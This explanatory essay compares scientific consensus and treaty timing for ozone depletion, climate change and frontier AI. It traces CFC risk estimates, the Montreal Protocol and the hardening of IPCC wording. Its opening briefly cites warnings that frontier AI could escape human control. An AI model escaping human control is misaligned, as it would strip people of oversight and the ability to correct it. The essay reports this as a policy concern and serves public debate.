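# How scientific consensus affects the timing of binding international limits on AI

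## What counts as a consensus, a binding limit and a delay

Since the Second World War, scientists have warned governments about fallout from nuclear tests, then the loss of the ozone layer, then the warming of the climate, all dangers that no country could keep out on its own. Governments eventually negotiated a treaty on each, but some took much longer than others. Some researchers and heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies now warn that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, could escape human control or give malicious users the means to do catastrophic harm. They want limits on what developers may build, but as of December 2026 no treaty sets any. Must governments wait until scientists agree before they accept such limits, and did they wait with the earlier hazards?

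Many people in the debate think waiting would be a mistake. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that the chance to act may pass before the evidence becomes clear (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Koh and Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that the warnings from technology companies require urgent international legal efforts. It is hard to judge whether governments need to wait, though, without first defining scientific consensus, a binding limit and a delay.

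### Four claims about a hazard

A scientific consensus is broad agreement among researchers in the relevant fields on a stated claim. People tend to leave out the claim when they discuss whether there is a consensus. The United Nations University policy brief *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) states that there is no scientific consensus yet on what AI really is and what impact it can have. That may well be true, but readers cannot tell from it whether researchers disagree about whether AI is dangerous, or only about how dangerous it is and how soon.

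Researchers can agree or differ on at least four things about a hazard: whether it exists, what causes it, how large the harm will be and when it will come, and what would reduce it. Hazard agreement means that researchers agree that a hazard exists and what causes it, even if they don't agree on the size or timing of the harm. A projection is a quantified estimate of that size or timing under stated assumptions.

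Suppose that boatyards begin to use a new hull paint, and oysters near the harbours start to die. Every marine biologist who has studied the paint agrees that it kills oyster larvae and has traced the deaths to the same ingredient. They don't know how fast that ingredient breaks down in cold water. Half assume it takes months and project that the coast will lose a twentieth of its oysters in thirty years, while the other half assume it takes decades and project that the coast will lose most of them. One newspaper could accurately report that scientists agree the paint is dangerous, and another that they are divided over it.

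In radiation biology, for example, scientists have argued for decades about whether small doses do damage, though neither side doubts that large doses do. In 1939 the geneticist Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri presented work on fruit flies from which he inferred that exposure to radiation had no safe threshold, according to *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri* (2026). In the 1950s the chemist Linus Pauling, who campaigned against nuclear tests, also rejected the idea of a safe level, according to the history *1945–1964 WHO's Right to Health?*. Between 2009 and 2025 the toxicologist Edward Calabrese published articles attacking the evidence for the no-threshold view.

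What governments need scientists to settle depends on the kind of limit they are considering. To ban an activity outright, they have to believe that it causes serious harm, but they don't need a precise figure. To set a ceiling, they also need some view of how much is too much, so disagreement over projections becomes disagreement over the number in the treaty. In late 2024, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* noted that AI research, unlike climate science, had no widely accepted methods of long-term forecasting, and that expert estimates of when AI would reach a given level of performance could differ by decades or even centuries.

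### Bodies that assess the evidence

To find out what scientists agree on, governments usually set up an assessment body, a panel that reviews the evidence but doesn't make policy. The publication date of its report is often the closest thing to an official date for a consensus. Assessment bodies differ in how much control governments keep over the text of the reports, and in which claims about a hazard the reports may address.

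In December 1955 the UN General Assembly created an early model, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, by adopting the resolution *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955) without a vote. Delegates had debated whether to wait in the weeks before. On 2 November, Australia told a General Assembly committee that there was apparently no cause for alarm so far, but that a hundred years might pass before anyone could assess the genetic effects, so a worldwide research effort should begin. Two days later, another delegate told the same committee that there was already enough prima facie evidence of a real danger, and that states must take steps to ward it off.

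The radiation committee assesses only levels of exposure and their effects, and leaves the benefits of nuclear technology and protection against radiation to other bodies, according to the UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006). Its members can therefore report whether radiation does harm and how much, but not what to do about it. Velasco and colleagues think this division of work has protected the committee's authority for nearly seven decades, but has also made it somewhat slow to take up new issues.

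The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988, has a wider brief that includes ways of cutting emissions and adapting to warming. Governments also control it more tightly, since 195 of them approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. Velasco and colleagues say the benefits of this procedure include political support, while its drawbacks include delay and the chance that governments will soften what a summary stresses. Using IPCC summaries to date a consensus may therefore place it too late, because a statement appears only once governments have approved it, and most climate scientists may have believed it for years by then.

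Other panels belong to an existing treaty. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, has three, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. They cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, including substitutes for the chemicals. Panels like these can help states tighten their limits, but they cannot explain why states accepted the first limits, since the treaty came before the panels.

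The UN's AI panel is not part of any treaty. Neither is the panel on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, which the General Assembly decided to create in December 2024, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The AI panel is to report every year, whereas older panels have often taken five to seven years, but no one will be obliged to accept its findings. Velasco and colleagues recall that more than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, and that the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result.

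### What makes a limit binding

A binding limit is a treaty provision that legally requires states to cap, reduce or forbid a specified activity.

Whether an agreement creates legal duties depends on what the parties intended, not on its title. Under the criteria in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999), a treaty is a written agreement under international law, between states or international organisations, intended to create legal rights and duties. Diplomats often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are only stating aspirations, as they did at Rio in 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that in September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. This declaration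 looks much more like a statement of aspirations than a treaty.

Many binding treaties restrict very little. After the Chernobyl accident, states agreed in 1986 on a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders, but doesn't limit how many reactors they build. A framework convention also binds its parties, but it covers only aims, research and procedures, and leaves specific limits to a later treaty, usually a protocol. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was the framework for protecting the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol set the limits. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, such protocols make treaty-making simpler and faster. A sceptic could object that this method also lets governments announce a treaty years before they give anything up.

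A voluntary pledge can include a real cap without a treaty. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that AI developers jointly cap their systems' capabilities until they pass a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring how those systems behave. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the proposal but objects that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. He sees the same weakness in rules that one country adopts alone.

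National law is a partial exception to that second point, because it can have effects abroad. The European Union's AI Act is fully binding on developers anywhere in the world who put their systems on the European market. But a firm can avoid the Act by staying out of that market, and the Act does not commit governments outside the Union to anything.

An agreement to keep talking is even further from a binding limit. In November 2026, states at UN talks on autonomous weapons gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

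### From an agreed text to a legal duty

Even a treaty with strict limits usually binds no state on the day its text is adopted. Adoption only fixes the form and content of the text. At an international conference, it takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. States then sign the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet commit a state to the terms, but from then on the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

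A state consents to a treaty's obligations by ratifying it. The time between signature and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. The last step is entry into force, when the treaty begins to bind the states that have consented. Treaties among many states commonly require a fixed number of consents first, and according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, some require that a certain category of states be among those consenting. Such a condition could matter a good deal for AI, since a handful of countries host most of the leading developers.

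Bringing a treaty into force can take years. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in March 1985, needed twenty ratifications, and entered into force in September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol under it. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime, but they cannot bind states that don't join. France and China never joined the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and they continued such tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

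### Where a delay starts and ends

A delay is the time between two events, and writers on this subject can choose from many starting points and endpoints. The delay can start when someone first proposes the hypothesis, when scientists produce a first joint assessment, or when they agree on the cause. It can end with a framework convention, the first binding limits, or limits strict enough to matter. Anyone who chooses the last of these endpoints has to say what would show that the limits are strict enough, such as a fall in the harmful emissions.

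The choice of starting date can greatly change the measured delay. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their hypothesis about ozone in 1974, eleven years before the framework convention and thirteen before the first limits. Counted from the 1985 report of a hole over Antarctica, the delay before those limits was only two years. Comparing that figure with a climate delay counted from the earliest warnings about carbon dioxide exaggerates how much faster ozone diplomacy was, because the ozone count starts late and the climate count starts early.

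For climate change, the delay can be positive or negative, depending on which statement counts as the consensus. Scientists who met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 already suspected that human activity was contributing to warming. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, the IPCC wrote of "a discernible human influence on global climate" in a 1995 report. Governments adopted their framework convention on climate in 1992, seven years after the second Villach meeting and three years before the IPCC report.

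A short interval between a scientific report and a treaty also doesn't prove that the science led to the treaty. The UN's radiation committee reported in 1958 and 1962, and states signed the ban on atmospheric tests in 1963. The UN Information Service says the reports laid the scientific grounds for the treaty, but this is the UN's own account of its committee, written for an anniversary. Békés (2018), in *The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, thinks the treaty's reputation as an early piece of arms control between the superpowers has hidden its importance as an environmental agreement. Some historians have argued that the committee served to delay the ban that campaigners wanted. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a standstill on tests in April 1954, before the committee existed and nine years before the treaty was signed.

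For AI, the delay has no end date yet, and its start is debatable. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* includes among the candidates for AI's "Villach" moment the release of ChatGPT, the open letters that presented AI as a possible threat to human existence, and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed. These all fall between November 2022 and November 2023, which makes the delay three to four years as of December 2026. But none of them was a joint assessment by scientists. Counting from the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024, makes it about two and a half years. If the delay is counted from agreement on the cause, whether it has started depends on what AI researchers agree about.

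## What scientists knew when governments limited ozone-depleting chemicals

In September 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), thirteen years after two chemists warned that these gases could thin the ozone layer. In the meantime, scientists reassessed the danger every few years and usually gave a numerical estimate, so each decision can be compared with what they believed at the time. The estimates doubled, then fell by more than three quarters, and governments signed their first ozone treaty when the latest US estimate was the lowest yet.

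### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About nine tenths of it lies more than ten kilometres up, mostly in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise harm people, animals and plants. The ozone layer contains very little ozone. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator on ozone, told the American Physical Society in 2001 that the whole layer would be no thicker than gauze if it were brought down to the ground.

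CFCs became popular because they hardly react with anything. They don't burn, poison people or corrode metal, and manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. The same stability lets them reach the stratosphere. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down quickly, so they last for decades while the winds carry them around the world and upwards. In the middle and upper stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light finally splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then go through a cycle of two reactions:

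Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, which sunlight has split from another ozone molecule, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can start again, so it acts as a catalyst. Cicerone calls the number of times this cycle repeats the chain length in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, a paper commissioned for a 1982 report of the US National Academy of Sciences. He explains that with a chain length of 10,000, a gas at about one part per billion can control the amount of another gas at ten parts per million.

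The cycle stops when chlorine becomes part of a compound that doesn't destroy ozone, such as hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate. Chemists call these compounds reservoirs, because other reactions can release the chlorine again. To calculate how much ozone a tonne of CFCs will destroy, they need to know how fast chlorine enters and leaves the reservoirs at every altitude. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported at least 192 chemical reactions in the system and another 48 triggered by light.

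### The first warning and the aerosol ban

When Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their hypothesis in 1974, chemists already knew that a trace gas could destroy ozone. Paul Crutzen had shown in 1970 that natural nitrogen oxides do so, and Harold Johnston had argued in 1971 that exhaust from planned supersonic aircraft would add to the effect. Molina and Rowland were the first to claim that CFCs would release enough chlorine to destroy a significant amount of ozone. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss from CFCs, and Benedick recalls that the hypothesis met a "firestorm of criticism".

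The academy released two reports on 13 September 1976, one on the chemistry and one on the wider environmental effects, according to *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977). Its reviewers accepted the hypothesis and estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7.5% of the ozone layer, with a plausible range of 2% to 20%. The academy also advised the government to postpone regulation, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, NJIT's chronology of the ozone dispute.

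US agencies followed that advice only briefly. In October 1976 the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to phase out CFCs in aerosols. The next month the Consumer Product Safety Commission agreed to draft a ban on CFC sprays in products such as household cleaners. The US ban on CFCs in non-essential aerosols took effect in October 1978. Most European countries and Japan were more cautious, according to Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*.

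So the United States restricted CFCs based on a mechanism and a very uncertain projection, before anyone had measured ozone loss. But the ban was cheap. Benedick says consumers had already abandoned CFC sprays by the time the government acted, and the alternatives were familiar. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) lists roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane. The ban also did not cover refrigeration, foams or solvents. The ban therefore does not show that a government would accept costly limits on the same evidence.

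### Why the estimates doubled and then collapsed

In August 1977 Congress ordered the EPA to report every two years on research into the ozone layer. The EPA sought help from the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, according to the council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982). The academy's panels repeatedly revised their estimate of ozone loss.

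In 1979 the panel more than doubled the estimate of ozone loss, to 16.5%, and expected half of that loss within thirty years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a British government study had meanwhile called such estimates doubtful because the process was so poorly understood. According to the European Commission (1980), the models gave 18.6%, and the panel lowered this to allow for effects that the models left out, chiefly the possible destruction of some CFCs in the lower atmosphere and the gases' own greenhouse effect. Researchers working for NASA estimated, with 95% probability, that the loss would be between 7.5% and 29.8%.

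The academy cut its estimate to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and to between 2% and 4% in 1984, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered* reported. The 1984 estimate was entirely outside the range that NASA's researchers had given a 95% probability five years earlier.

Modellers calculated all these percentages for steady state, the point at which the atmosphere would stop changing if factories kept releasing CFCs at a constant rate. CFCs would take more than a century to reach it. The estimates also assumed slightly different emission rates, which could explain part of the change from one estimate to the next.

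A group at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California repeated one calculation almost every year, always with CFC emissions at the 1974 rate but with the latest chemistry. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues reproduce the results in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of a 1985 assessment by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The calculated ozone loss was 14% in 1975, 7% in 1977, 19% in 1979, 5% in 1981, 4% in 1984 and 7% in 1985. Because the emissions were the same every time, these changes came from updates to the chemistry.

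Most of the changes in predicted ozone loss came from hydroxyl, a very reactive molecule made of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom. Hydroxyl releases ozone-destroying chlorine from hydrogen chloride. It also converts nitrogen dioxide, which destroys ozone too, into nitric acid, which does not. A model with more hydroxyl at heights of 20 to 30 kilometres therefore predicts more damage from CFCs and less from aircraft exhaust. Johnston and colleagues could check this because the Livermore group had also run the calculation for an imaginary fleet of supersonic aircraft. From 1977 on, the aircraft result tended to improve when the CFC result got worse, and vice versa. In the 1978 calculation, the aircraft increased the ozone layer by 4%.

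Nobody had measured hydroxyl at those heights, so modellers had to calculate it from laboratory measurements of the reactions that make and remove it. One of the pre-1979 revisions Cicerone charts concerned a reaction of nitric oxide that produces hydroxyl. After 1979, chemists found that several reactions that use up hydroxyl, including its reaction with nitric acid, went faster than they had thought. The models then had less hydroxyl and chlorine monoxide below 30 kilometres, which matched balloon measurements better, and the estimated ozone loss fell to about 6%. Cicerone warned that the estimates could well keep rising and falling. The Los Angeles Times called it a coincidence that most of the better measurements had lowered the estimate.

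| Year | Estimated eventual loss | Livermore model, emissions held at the 1974 rate | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% (academy) | 14% in 1975, 7% in 1977 | US aerosol ban, 1978 |
| 1979 | 16.5% (academy) | 19% | European cap on production capacity and US plan for a freeze, 1980 |
| 1982 | 5–9% (academy) | 5% in 1981 | Continued talks on a convention |
| 1984 | 2–4% (academy) | 4% | Vienna Convention, without limits, March 1985 |
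| 1985 | 5–9% (WMO and NASA) | 7% | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 |

The highest estimate led to some action. In March 1980 the European Community decided that its members should not expand their capacity to make the two main CFCs and should use 30% less of them in aerosols. In April the EPA announced that the United States intended to freeze all CFC production at the 1979 level, but the plan stalled. Robert Watson, the chemist who organised the international assessments, gave several reasons in a 1995 conversation, published in full as *Interview with Robert Watson* (Grundmann, 2015). Ronald Reagan had become president and appointed people who cared less about the environment, the EPA was split, a recession had flattened emissions, and the models were predicting the smallest ozone losses yet. With so many causes, nobody can say that the lower estimates alone stopped the freeze.

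### What stayed firm while the numbers moved

Scientists consistently took the danger seriously. Cicerone wrote that field measurements had supported every element of Molina and Rowland's hypothesis, and that there was no serious doubt that chlorine would strongly attack ozone at a height of about 40 kilometres. In October 1981 an expert committee of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that a risk from CFCs was "still most likely", according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1982)307* (1982).

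Scientists agreed that CFCs were damaging the upper stratosphere, which counts as hazard agreement under the definitions used so far, but they had only projections of the harm to people on the ground. The amount of ultraviolet light that reaches the ground depends on all the ozone overhead, and most of that ozone lies well below 40 kilometres. Cicerone thought it possible that extra ozone would form lower down as the upper layer thinned, leaving the total almost unchanged. Even then, he expected the ozone to shift between heights and latitudes, which could affect the climate.

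The number of competing reports made this agreement hard to see. Watson counted six or seven assessments in about two years around 1980, from bodies including the academy, NASA, the European Commission and the British government. He says industry and others dwelt on the differences between them. He persuaded the agencies to sponsor a single international assessment instead, and recalls that once the researchers sat down together, some of their differences almost disappeared. The sponsors could suggest authors but could not review or censor the text, so governments had much less control over it than they have over the IPCC's summaries.

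### The Vienna Convention and the hole over Antarctica

The governments that met in Vienna in March 1985 therefore had a well-supported mechanism, a recent estimate that ozone would fall by only 2% to 4%, and no confirmed loss anywhere. They adopted a framework convention on research and the exchange of information but could not agree on worldwide controls. The only passage from Vienna on emissions, quoted by Grundmann, "urged" states to control them "to the maximum extent practicable", which left each government to judge what was practicable. The conference also asked UNEP to resume talks on a protocol, with the aim of adopting one in 1987.

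Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues from the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. They compared 1980 to 1984 with 1957 to 1973 and found losses of 5% to 30%, depending on the season. For October 1984 alone, NJIT gives a loss of 40%. In August, NASA confirmed the hole with satellite data. According to Benedick, the British government, which still opposed strong controls, stopped funding the Antarctic research in 1985. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, which also did not want controls but wanted the uncertainty resolved, replaced the funding.

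No model had predicted an ozone loss like the one Farman's paper reported. In the joint assessment, the best comparison Johnston and colleagues could offer was a model from the Max Planck Institute in Mainz, which showed 2% to 3% less ozone over the South Pole. They devoted one paragraph to Farman's paper and thought it "premature" to do more than note the paper with great interest and recommend close attention.

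Chemists later found that the models, which contained mainly reactions between gases, had left out important reactions on the surface of cloud particles. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and these reactions release chlorine from compounds that do not themselves destroy ozone. When the sun returns in spring, the freed chlorine destroys most of the ozone at those heights within weeks. Johnston and colleagues had asked for laboratory experiments on surface reactions, and had cautioned that nobody could quantify the uncertainty from chemistry not yet recognised. Because of the missing reactions, the problem was much larger than it had seemed in the early 1980s, when improved reaction rates had made it look smaller.

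### What the 1985 assessment could tell negotiators

The joint WMO and NASA assessment was the main scientific text during the talks on a protocol, and it projected greater ozone loss than the academy's latest report. If emissions continued at the 1980 rate, models that treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column projected an eventual loss of about 5% to 8%. Models that also distinguished latitudes projected about 9% on average, with 4% in the tropics, 9% in temperate regions and 14% near the poles. The temperate figure was uncomfortable for the governments most involved, since nearly all CFC-producing countries lay in that zone.

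Johnston and colleagues acknowledged that these figures were uncertain. Two researchers had run a model 329 times, each time picking reaction rates at random within their margins of error. With emissions at the 1985 rate, results within one standard deviation of the average ranged from a 0.3% to an 11.1% loss of ozone. Johnston and colleagues warned readers not to be unduly surprised if the 7% calculated in 1985 became 4% or 12% by 1988.

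The predicted ozone loss also depended on other gases. Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide were all increasing, and they alter the temperature and chemistry of the stratosphere. With enough of these gases included and CFC emissions at about 80% of their level at the time, the column models predicted anything from a 3.5% loss to a tiny gain. Their results were much closer for rapid growth in CFC emissions. If emissions rose by 3% a year, the predicted loss reached 10% after seventy years and was still accelerating, even with the other gases included.

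These calculations supported a freeze much more clearly than any particular cut, because the harm that the models agreed on came from growth in emissions. None of the standard year-by-year scenarios for the atmosphere had emissions falling. Around the time of the Vienna Convention, a US senator asked Watson what he would do, and Watson recommended at least a global freeze and a cut of perhaps 20%. He later told Grundmann that this recommendation involved a good deal of politics as well as science.

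### The terms of the Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered eight substances: five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries had to freeze CFC production and consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut them to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. They had to freeze halons from 1992, but not cut them. Developing countries that used very little of these substances could delay these steps by ten years.

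Article 4 of the Protocol restricted trade with states that did not join. Within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, parties had to stop importing the controlled substances from non-parties, and restrictions on exports and on products containing CFCs would follow. A country that refused to join would therefore lose customers among the parties, and a manufacturer would gain little by moving its plant to a country without limits. The Protocol could enter into force only after at least eleven states, together accounting for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it. It entered into force in January 1989.

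The drafters also made it possible to revise the limits as the science changed. Under Article 6, the parties had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels. If the parties could not reach consensus, two thirds of them could tighten the cuts for substances already on the list, provided they represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. Such an adjustment bound every party, including those that voted against it, and needed no new ratification. Adding a substance to the list required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it.

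The parties could also have weakened the limits. The final step from 80% to 50% was to take effect unless a large majority of them voted otherwise in light of the expert reports. Governments had thus agreed that the cut would go ahead by default if the science stayed uncertain, and those that wanted a weaker limit would need that majority. Benedick describes the treaty as a process for narrowing the uncertainties, designed to change over time.

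### What remained unexplained at the signing

Benedick says the science was still speculative when governments signed the agreement. Each time researchers refined their models, they got different and often contradictory results. Measurements showed neither the ozone loss that theory predicted at middle latitudes nor any of the expected harm to health and crops. Researchers had measured a huge loss over Antarctica, but they did not agree on its cause.

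Scientists had three explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole. Chlorine from CFCs and bromine from halons might be destroying the ozone, nitrogen oxides produced by a peak in solar activity might be destroying it, or a change in the winds might be lifting air with little ozone from below. According to Watson, evidence from a 1986 expedition to McMurdo Station pointed to chlorine and bromine but did not prove that they were the cause.

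In August and September 1987, NASA and its partners flew research aircraft from Punta Arenas in Chile into the ozone hole. They found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. One of the flights with the clearest results was on 16 September, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol, but the team did not announce its first findings until the end of the month. Watson says that after the campaign, 99.9% of the scientific community had no doubt about the cause.

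Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that the chemicals were depleting the ozone layer, although in the case of the Antarctic ozone hole the proof came only two weeks later. Governments knew that research aircraft were investigating the hole and could have waited a few weeks for the results. They had reason to act without them, since the US position rested on the long-term threat to the whole ozone layer.

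### From halving CFCs to ending them

In March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of more than a hundred scientists, published its reanalysis of ground station and satellite records that researchers had argued about for years. Rowland pressed the panel to examine each latitude and season separately instead of using a yearly global average, and this revealed a decline that the average had hidden. The panel found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north, where most people in rich countries live, had fallen by 1.7% to 3% from 1969 to 1986.

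Benedick and Grundmann disagree about how much the panel settled, but they are describing different ozone losses. Benedick writes that the "smoking gun" tying CFCs to the Antarctic hole came in March 1988. By then the evidence that chlorine caused the hole was very strong, mostly because of the flights. Grundmann objects that the panel agreed only that ozone was declining globally, not on the cause. For the smaller decline in the north, the panel could say that it had happened and that CFCs might explain some or all of it.

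Scientists had also realized that the 1987 limits were too weak. Because CFCs last for decades, halving emissions only slows the build-up of chlorine. Lawrence Hall of Science's *Global Efforts to Recover Ozone* notes that further research showed the ozone layer would not recover under the original cuts, and that safer materials could replace the chemicals. In 1989, the World Meteorological Organization published a new assessment with an appendix in which more than fifty scientists examined possible substitutes. Fifteen CFC producers paid for that part.

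In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000. They also added two widely used solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, to the list of controlled substances and set up a fund to help developing countries comply. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the end date forward to 1996 for CFCs and to 1994 for halons, and put limits on the pesticide methyl bromide and on the chemicals many firms were using as temporary substitutes for CFCs. The list eventually grew from eight substances to more than ninety.

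Watson thought that policy had kept reasonable pace with the science, though with hindsight he would have taken each step a few years earlier. He recalls that Rowland found the whole process very slow. If the delay is counted until governments agreed to stop production altogether, it lasted sixteen years from the hypothesis instead of thirteen.

### The ozone hole as a focusing event

Many people remember the Montreal Protocol as the world's response to the ozone hole. The hole fits the description of a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that moves a danger up the political agenda, better than most environmental damage does. It had been growing for several years, but the public learned of it all at once. Ozone loss is invisible, but satellite maps showed a hole the size of a continent. Grundmann argues that this changed how people pictured the ozone layer, from a fabric slowly wearing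 thin to one with a hole that no scientist had expected.

The people who negotiated the treaty attribute less influence to the ozone hole. Watson says that for the US government the hole was "irrelevant on paper", because officials had already decided to push for a freeze and a 50% cut. He advised them to argue as if there were no hole, because he feared the whole effort would backfire if governments used the hole to justify the treaty and it turned out to be natural. He believed that the threat to the global ozone layer was enough to justify the Protocol either way.

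The hole may still have influenced officials in Washington even if they left it out of their official case, since the Protocol talks of 1986 and 1987 all took place after Farman's paper. Watson says the hole did not harm the US position. He also believes it mattered a great deal to the Europeans, who had been more reluctant. He had shown European politicians the satellite images, while telling them that nobody had yet proved the cause, and thought the images made an impression. But he calls this a "very personal deduction", and he is not a neutral judge of how well his own presentations worked.

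The timing also leaves the ozone hole's influence unclear. The Vienna conference had aimed for a protocol in 1987 when only a small group of researchers knew about the hole, so the hole cannot explain why governments were negotiating. It may help explain why they agreed to such a large cut. Around the time of Vienna, Watson had suggested about 20%, and two years later governments accepted 50%. But in those two years the joint assessment also raised the projected ozone loss, CFC emissions grew again after the recession, and from 1986 US producers no longer opposed controls. Any of these changes could have led governments to accept the larger cut.

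The case that the ozone hole influenced governments is stronger for the period after 1987. By the time the parties met in London, scientists had traced the hole to chlorine, and a government could cite it without the risk that had worried Watson. Benedick says that governments moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty once they had that proof. But the ozone decline over the northern hemisphere, which the Trends Panel reported at almost the same time, also contributed, and it affected far more voters.

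## How limits on greenhouse gases lagged behind scientific agreement

In 1979, a panel of American scientists found no reason to doubt that more carbon dioxide in the air would change the climate. Governments first agreed to numerical limits on greenhouse gases eighteen years later, in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and only developed countries accepted them. Those limits expired at the end of 2020. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, states must publish plans for their emissions but need not reach any particular level.

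### Predicting the warming before anyone could detect it

Greenhouse gases let sunlight reach the ground and absorb part of the heat the ground gives off. According to the IPCC's *Introduction* to its 1990 report, the Earth's surface averages about 15°C and would average −18°C without these gases. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, so scientists had long expected some warming but did not know whether it would be large enough to matter.

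In July 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney and eight colleagues met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to check the predictions of the first detailed computer models. They looked for an overlooked effect that could reduce the predicted warming to almost nothing and found none. The National Research Council, which published their report, warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late", because the oceans absorb heat slowly and would delay any visible change. By the time a government could see the warming, it would already be committed to a good deal more.

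Charney's panel was American and considered mainly carbon dioxide. In October 1985, two UN agencies and the International Council of Scientific Unions brought experts from many countries to Villach, Austria, to consider other greenhouse gases too. According to the International Science Council, which succeeded the organizing council, the experts concluded that all the gases together could have the same effect as a doubling of carbon dioxide before the middle of the twenty-first century. They said a stable climate was "no longer a good assumption" for planning investments. *Villach Konferenz*, a page from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, dates the expected warming to the first half of the century.

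The Villach scientists attended as individuals and did not commit any government to act. In 1988 a conference of officials and researchers in Toronto made a non-binding call for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. In 1990 the Second World Climate Conference's *Conference Statement* described the IPCC's conclusions as "the international consensus of scientific understanding", and gave a predicted warming of 2°C to 5°C over the next century if nobody cut emissions. 1990 is therefore a cautious date for agreement that climate change was a hazard, and one could argue for 1985 or even 1979.

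### How the IPCC's wording hardened

By 1990, scientists agreed that the climate would warm, but they took much longer to agree on whether people had already warmed it. The world had warmed by 0.3°C to 0.6°C in a century, roughly as the models predicted, but the climate can also vary that much naturally.

To separate natural from human causes, researchers compared the temperature patterns each would produce. A brighter sun would warm the air at all heights, while extra greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. They also ran their models with only natural causes, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun, then added human ones and checked which result was closer to the measurements. As the records grew longer and the models improved, natural causes explained less and less of the observed changes.

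| IPCC report | What the panel wrote about human influence | Numerical limits under the climate treaties |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far "could be largely due to this natural variability" | None |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" human influence | None, only an aim for developed countries |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years (a chance above 66%) | Kyoto limits agreed, not yet in force |
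| 2007 | They "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century (above 90%) | Kyoto limits in force, to apply from 2008 |
| 2013 | Human influence was "extremely likely" the dominant cause (above 95%) | Second round of Kyoto limits agreed, not yet in force |
| 2021 | Human influence has "unequivocally" warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None since the end of 2020 |

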